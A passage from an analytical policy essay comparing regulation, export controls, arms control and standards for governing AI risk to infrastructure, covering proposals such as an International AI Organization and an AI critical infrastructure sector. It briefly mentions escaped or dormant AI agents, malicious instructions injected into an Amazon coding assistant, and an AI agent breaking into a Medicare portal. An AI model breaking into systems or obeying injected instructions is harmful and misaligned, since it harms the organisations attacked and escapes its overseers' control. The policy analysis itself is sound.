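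Adding the shares would also give the wrong total. If regulators prevented 30% of the loss at waterworks and standards independently prevented 20% of what remained, together they would prevent 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, not 50%. That is more than either would prevent alone, which is the basic reason to combine tracks.

### Three ways to combine the tracks

The most detailed combination of regulation and trade controls comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would work as follows:

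1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for advanced civilian AI.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organization checks whether the government is really doing so, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits how countries oversee airlines.
4. Members ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or whose suppliers used it. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

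The organization could require these bans as a condition of certification. A country that traded with an uncertified partner would then risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement wouldn't depend on each government's willingness to punish others. The proposal by Trager and colleagues would also keep foreign inspectors away from companies' secrets, because national regulators would deal with the companies.

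This design suits the escaped-agent scenario best, since it would put developers in every member country under similar rules. It could also require tests before a developer publishes weights. But it deliberately excludes military and intelligence systems, including the agents in the dormant-access scenario. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies lead the field, that arms control will be slow, and that civilian rules could test methods for later military ones. The import ban would be hard to apply to infrastructure, because a customs officer couldn't tell whether a pump controller contains code that a programmer wrote with help from an uncertified country's model.

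Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on chips instead. He first proposes national regulation of very large training runs, which could grow to include risk assessments before training and government approval before release. An international agency would monitor the national systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with companies.

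Controlling AI through chips is plausible because few companies make them. Belfield counts only one to three firms at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. He also says his plan would be much less attractive if computing power stopped driving progress, for example because better algorithms made it less important. Even if computing power keeps driving progress, the waterworks scenario is a problem for the plan. Approval before release might stop a dangerous model from becoming public, but once one is public, a gang can use it with very few chips. A regime for frontier training would also do little about a small dispatch tool trained without data from hot nights.

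In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) predict a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Countries could work on several problems at once and choose different partners for each, without waiting for a treaty. This prediction is the most realistic of the three and already describes 2026 fairly well. It is less useful as advice to governments, because it doesn't specify which institution should act when an AI agent gets into a hospital's computer systems.

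### The costs of combining

Klein and Patrick warn of gaps and redundancy, and the cases here contain both. The clearest gap is small utilities, because neither NERC's cyber standards nor the 2018 water law covers most of them. Mussington complains that Anthropic's Project Glasswing started without any water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives or regional hospitals. He wants the federal agencies responsible for each sector to arrange access for these organizations. The June executive order later gave CISA a similar task.

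Duplicate duties are mostly a nuisance, though they are harder on small organisations. If a high-risk AI tool caused a serious blackout in Europe, the power company would have to send a warning under the NIS2 directive within 24 hours, and the tool's provider might have to file a separate report under the AI Act within two days. Two reports can be useful if the company and the provider blame each other, but they burden a company that built its own tool, because the same few engineers have to write both while they restore the power.

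Klein and Patrick also expect countries to take an issue to whichever forum suits them. The United States arguably did so when it opposed detailed work on AI threats in a UN group open to every country, and then signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine chosen partners.

The most serious problem is that measures in one track can undermine those in another. The Commerce Department's export order cut infrastructure defenders off from Mythos 5 ten days after President Trump told agencies to help them get such models early. The first American draft rule on intrusion software also threatened the reporting of flaws that operators need fixed. A similar conflict may exist in biology, where Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules against the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

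China's draft controls could create a similar conflict. If Chinese companies stop publishing the weights of their best models, criminals will find it harder to get them, which helps protect small waterworks everywhere. But AISI was waiting for Moonshot to publish Kimi K3's weights so that it could test the model alongside other open ones. Without published weights, foreign testers would depend on whatever access a Chinese company and its government allowed, and utilities could get less warning of what the next model can do.

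## Was the present placement chosen or assumed?

Governments may have handled AI risk to infrastructure with the powers and laws they already had, without ever deciding which kind of institution should be responsible for it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two AI models offline under its power over exports, because it could use that power the same day. In 2023 the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to its inspections of wells and pumps, and the European Union modelled its AI Act on its laws for lifts and toys.

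This matters because people often defer to an existing arrangement on the assumption that somebody once had good reasons for it. The argument against deferring here has four premises:

1. Each track presupposes an answer about who causes the risk and who can stop it.
2. Governments have used whichever track already had legal authority, staff or a ready analogy.
3. Little public record shows officials comparing the tracks before they picked one.
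4. An arrangement that nobody compared with its alternatives deserves less deference than one that somebody chose for good reasons.

If these claims are true, the present placement deserves less deference than a reasoned choice would, though an unplanned arrangement can still work well.

### Theories of institutional choice

Komesar (1981), in *In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis*, argued that every legal decision involves a choice among imperfect institutions. He was criticising legal scholars who used economics to study how well markets worked but paid little attention to the alternatives. If a market handles a problem badly, the problem can only be moved to another institution, which may handle it worse. In his later book *Imperfect Alternatives*, he compares markets, the political process and courts, and treats the choice of institution as at least as important as the choice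 of goal.

Komesar compared institutions other than the four tracks, but his test also applies to Alejandro Mayorkas's defence of the Homeland Security framework as a way to avoid premature rules. Mayorkas identified a real weakness of regulation but didn't show that voluntary advice would protect a power grid any better. Critics of the framework can make the same mistake if they point to the little evidence that anyone adopted it but ignore that the EPA's attempt at binding rules for water utilities collapsed within eight months.

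Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains how an early choice can last even when it was partly an accident. He uses an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. After r red draws and b black ones, the chance that the next ball is red is

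(r + 1) / (r + b + 2)

The first draw has an even chance of being red. If it is, the chance of red rises to two in three, and after a second red to three in four. Once the urn holds 100 balls, another draw changes the proportions by less than one percentage point. The early draws are mostly luck, but they largely determine the result.

Pierson argues that in politics, each step down a path can make the next step in the same direction more attractive. A new institution is expensive to set up, its staff get better with practice, and other organisations adapt to it and come to expect it to last. American chip controls fit this description. After BIS, the export-control office, restricted sales to China in October 2022, chip companies hired compliance staff, Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and BIS learned where the loopholes were. By 2026 it was easier to extend those controls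 to rented chips than to persuade Congress to create something new.

But individual export rules have been easy to reverse. BIS abandoned the AI diffusion rule four months after issuing it, and in January 2026 it eased direct sales of some advanced chips to China. The licensing office and its legal powers lasted, and the next administration used them against Anthropic.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how problems move between institutions. They call an institution with authority over an issue a "venue", and the way people understand the issue its "image". The two affect each other. A small group of friendly officials and members of Congress was once in charge of American nuclear power. When its image changed from cheap energy to danger, opponents found the courts, state governments and other congressional committees more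 receptive.

Something similar may have happened with AI hacking in 2026. Testing models for dangerous abilities had been a technical job for specialists in the Commerce Department. Banks' fears for the payment system then helped draw in the Treasury, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's influence with the president could also explain its involvement. Either way, a bank can take its worries to the Treasury, while a waterworks with one IT employee has hardly any chance of changing who is in charge.

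In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable and an audience accepts that the threat justifies breaking the normal rules. They usually regarded this as a failure of ordinary politics.

In the export order against Anthropic, for example, officials cited a national security threat and wanted both models offline within hours. Asking then whether another agency would do the job better would have sounded like a delaying tactic. The theory helps explain why nobody publicly compared agencies that afternoon. It can't show that the order was a mistake because, by design, the theory doesn't address whether the threat was real.

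### How well the premises hold

The claim that each track depends on an assumption about the danger is clearly true of export controls and arms control. Export licensing can help only if the danger involves a foreign recipient, and a treaty can help only if the danger involves states that might comply with it. The claim is less true of regulation, because a legislature can put duties on operators, suppliers and developers in the same law, as the EU did. The assumption about the danger still matters a great deal. In the illustration with invented numbers, changing the main source of harm was enough to put a different track first.

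The present placement may also rest on assumptions about AI itself. The Federation of American Scientists describes three views in American policy debates. One holds that AI is largely a "mirage" of exaggerated claims, another that it is a powerful but "normal" technology like electricity, and a third that it could become an "autonomous power" that escapes human control. A town council that took the first view would worry mainly about paying for a forecasting tool that doesn't work. On the third view, the council can do very little, and the government should concentrate on the few companies that train frontier models. The Federation wants policymakers to state such assumptions so that others can test them.

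The evidence that governments use whatever is available is strongest for executive agencies in a hurry. The TSA, for example, regulated pipelines with an emergency power it already had. The November 2026 chip rule is a partial exception, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting and BIS mainly supplied the legal power. The claim fits legislatures badly, since Congress gave the energy regulator FERC new authority over grid reliability in 2005 and the EU passed a new law for AI.

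Those two laws also count against the claim that officials rarely compare the tracks. After blackouts in the western United States in 1996, an Energy Department task force recommended mandatory reliability standards, but Congress had still not made them law by the time of the 2003 blackout. The investigation of that blackout gave Congress evidence of how voluntary standards had performed before it combined standards with regulation, so this was a considered choice. But Congress was responding to overgrown trees and failed alarms, so its choice is weak evidence that the same arrangement suits an AI tool that gives bad advice.

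In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission weighed regulation against a voluntary approach. Its options included a voluntary labelling scheme, separate rules for particular sectors, mandatory rules for high-risk AI, and mandatory rules for all AI. It preferred mandatory rules for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes for the rest. None of the main options relied on export controls or a treaty, which is understandable for a law about the EU's internal market but leaves out attackers abroad.

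The drafting of the June 2026 order is harder to interpret, and both critics and defenders of the present placement can cite it. Several agencies took part, and an early draft reportedly made the review of new models mandatory, so someone evidently considered a binding rule and rejected it. But if Just Security is right that President Trump could not have imposed such a rule without a statute, existing legal authority limited the choice from the start.

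The export order against Anthropic, issued ten days later, is clearer evidence for the critics. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review. Officials may have discussed alternatives informally, but they have published no comparison of them.

Since 1993, a presidential order has required American agencies to consider alternatives to direct regulation, such as giving the public better information. But an agency naturally thinks first of alternatives it could carry out itself. A water regulator, for example, has little reason to ask whether an export licence or an agreement with China would protect pumps better than its own inspectors would.

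Agencies may also lack the information to compare risks across sectors. The GAO found that the sector risk assessments lacked estimates of likelihood and severity. Without these, officials can hardly tell whether the risk to water systems deserves more effort than the risk to the power grid.

The premise about the public record therefore remains unproven, because a handful of prominent cases can't establish that something is absent. Testing it properly would mean reading the impact assessments, hearings and agency papers behind each decision, and the government has kept some of the 2026 documents secret. The cases support the narrower claim that officials have sometimes compared mandatory rules with voluntary ones, but that comparisons which also include export controls and arms control are much harder to find outside academic work.

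American courts already apply a version of the premise about deference. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court sent the matter back for better reasons, without deciding that airbags were the right answer. Congress has exempted export controls, the fastest tool, from most challenges of this kind, so the officials who use them have the weakest legal duty to explain that choice.

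Pierson doubts that bad arrangements tend to disappear in politics, so the survival of the present placement may be little reason to trust it. A company with a poor product loses customers to a rival, but no rival regulator will take over water utilities if the EPA oversees them badly. Voters and officials also find it hard to tell which institution caused a failure, and elections encourage politicians to prefer quick results.

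Pierson also discusses an objection from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who think that a bad path matters only if someone could have found a better one with the information available. He rejects this as a limit on what historians and social scientists should study, but accepts that it is probably the right standard for policy. Anyone who wants to move AI risk to a different institution therefore has to name one that could realistically do better, as well as show that nobody planned the present arrangement.

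### The nuclear analogy

Scholars who ask what AI policy can learn from nuclear weapons and nuclear power make some of the most open comparisons of institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works, which cover early attempts to control nuclear weapons, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

A popular proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Hatz finds that most analyses stress the idea's limits. Software is hard to inspect, governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

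Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy, because a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, for example by helping policymakers avoid repeating a failure. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected this Baruch Plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals are unlikely to accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. This is relevant to Washington's attempt to discuss AI incidents with Beijing while restricting China's access to chips.

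The review can't show how far the nuclear analogy has shaped actual policy, because Hatz selected only works that use it. She notes that the EU AI Act follows product-safety law instead, but her impression is that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads to the wrong approach. She classifies artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, as an information technology, like the internet or radio. Such technologies do physical damage only through something else, such as a water plant or a fighter jet. She argues that states have agreed to binding limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but at best to informal cooperation on information technologies. She therefore expects norms and regulation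 for AI rather than arms control.

Dumbacher's prediction fits the US–China channel, but she overstates the historical contrast. The international Radio Regulations, which keep countries from accidentally jamming each other's broadcasts, and the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime are both binding treaties. States have accepted binding rules on information technology when they had a common interest and did not have to give up a weapon.

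The nuclear analogy also doesn't show which track should handle AI risk, because nuclear technology is governed through all four. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors, a group of supplier countries coordinates export controls, treaties limit weapons and their spread, and engineers build reactor vessels to a professional society's code. No one designed the whole system in advance. The supplier countries organised themselves only after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Anyone who compares AI to nuclear technology still has to say which part of nuclear governance they mean, and for which AI risk.

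### In defence of using what exists

In an emergency, it is sensible to use whatever authority exists. The TSA was able to impose binding rules on pipeline companies within three weeks this way, while the power standards had taken almost four years. If officials believed in June 2026 that Fable 5 could help attackers break into banks and power companies, they couldn't wait for a study of which agency was best suited to stop it.

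This reply is convincing for the first weeks but weakens over time. The TSA was still renewing emergency directives years after the attack. Congress could let officials act first and require them to publish a comparison within, say, six months if they want to keep the measure. Officials could still act quickly, but an improvised arrangement could not last as long without stated reasons. The export order ended within 18 days, so this requirement would not have slowed it.

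Another reply is that specialised agencies can divide the work well without a plan. NERC noticed the danger of data centres disconnecting at the same time because it routinely investigates disturbances. It didn't need a national AI strategy to do so, and an AI agency without power engineers might have missed the problem. Sector agencies know their equipment and the people who run it. They can also try different approaches, so that a mistake in one sector doesn't spread to the others.

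An unplanned division of work leaves gaps between agencies, such as the small waterworks, and their measures can conflict, as when the export order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that protect infrastructure. An agency that does its own job well has no particular reason to notice either problem. Even good sector agencies therefore need someone to check what they leave out, though that is a much smaller job than redistributing all the work.

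### Who would lead an AI sector?

A 2026 proposal gives the US government a chance to make such a choice openly. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks the president to designate AI as the 17th critical infrastructure sector. The sector would cover the companies that develop and deliver models, their data centres, and the makers of specialised chips. The president would assign a lead agency to coordinate with the industry, and the companies would come under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

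CISA has proposed four conditions for designating a new sector. The sector's parts must serve a common function, its disruption must do severe harm, existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and designation must bring real benefits. The condition about existing rules is close to Komesar's test because it requires someone to look at what other institutions already do, but it doesn't require them to consider whether a new lead agency would do better.

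In 2024 the Biden administration declined to designate space systems and the bioeconomy as critical infrastructure sectors. Officials said that a separate space sector made no sense because space was already part of so many others, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI has distinctive risks, such as the theft of model weights, and that no agency has adequate authority over them. The second point is fair. But the objection to a space sector applies to AI at least as well, since the group itself describes how deeply government, finance and energy already depend on AI.

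The proposal mainly protects the AI industry. It treats developers and data centres mostly as victims, and cites Iranian attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Utilities would benefit indirectly. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. Better security at Amazon would protect every software supplier that uses the tool, including those that write programs for power companies.

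Designation would help less when a developer's agent attacks someone else, because the 2022 reporting law covers incidents that a company itself experiences. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia experienced the incident, so an American developer in the same position might have nothing to report.

The group doesn't say which agency should lead. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* says the group chose CISA, but the proposal only gives CISA particular tasks, such as auditing data centres. SC Media also notes that Commerce and the Treasury already have large roles in AI policy. CISA would probably focus first on attacks on operators, Commerce on stolen technology and the industry's competitiveness, and the Treasury on banks. The Energy Department, which knows the grid, could easily be left out again.

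### What a considered choice would have to show

To choose between CISA and Commerce as the lead, the president would need to state which harm the designation should reduce and who could prevent it. If the main worry is a foreign government stealing model weights, the developers can do the most to prevent it, and Commerce already deals with them and with technology transfers. If the worry is a model that helps criminals break into waterworks, the utilities matter more, and CISA has better contacts with them.

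He would then have to compare CISA, Commerce and the option of having no lead agency on the same cases, because judging CISA by its worst failure and Commerce by its plans would be unfair. The comparison should also account for the disruption of changing agencies, since a presidential memorandum doesn't automatically transfer experienced staff and working relationships.

Shaffer (2013) argues that such comparisons are empty without evidence of how institutions work in practice, including who has power within them. An organisation chart would show that Commerce has both export-control officials and AI testers, but not that in June 2026 the head of the export office had to point to the testers when Congress asked whether his office had done its own analysis. A list of CISA's responsibilities would not show how many small utilities ever act on its advice, so someone would have to ask the utilities.

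The White House could publish which options it compared, which harms it considered most serious and why it preferred one agency, while withholding the details of classified tests. A utility that disagreed with the choice would then know which reasons to dispute.

The decision should also set a review date and name the evidence that would change it. One useful measure would be how the lead agency learned of serious incidents over its first 18 months. If it heard about most of them from victims or journalists rather than from the developers it was supposed to be coordinating, the president would have good reason to try another agency or ask Congress to legally require developers to report them.
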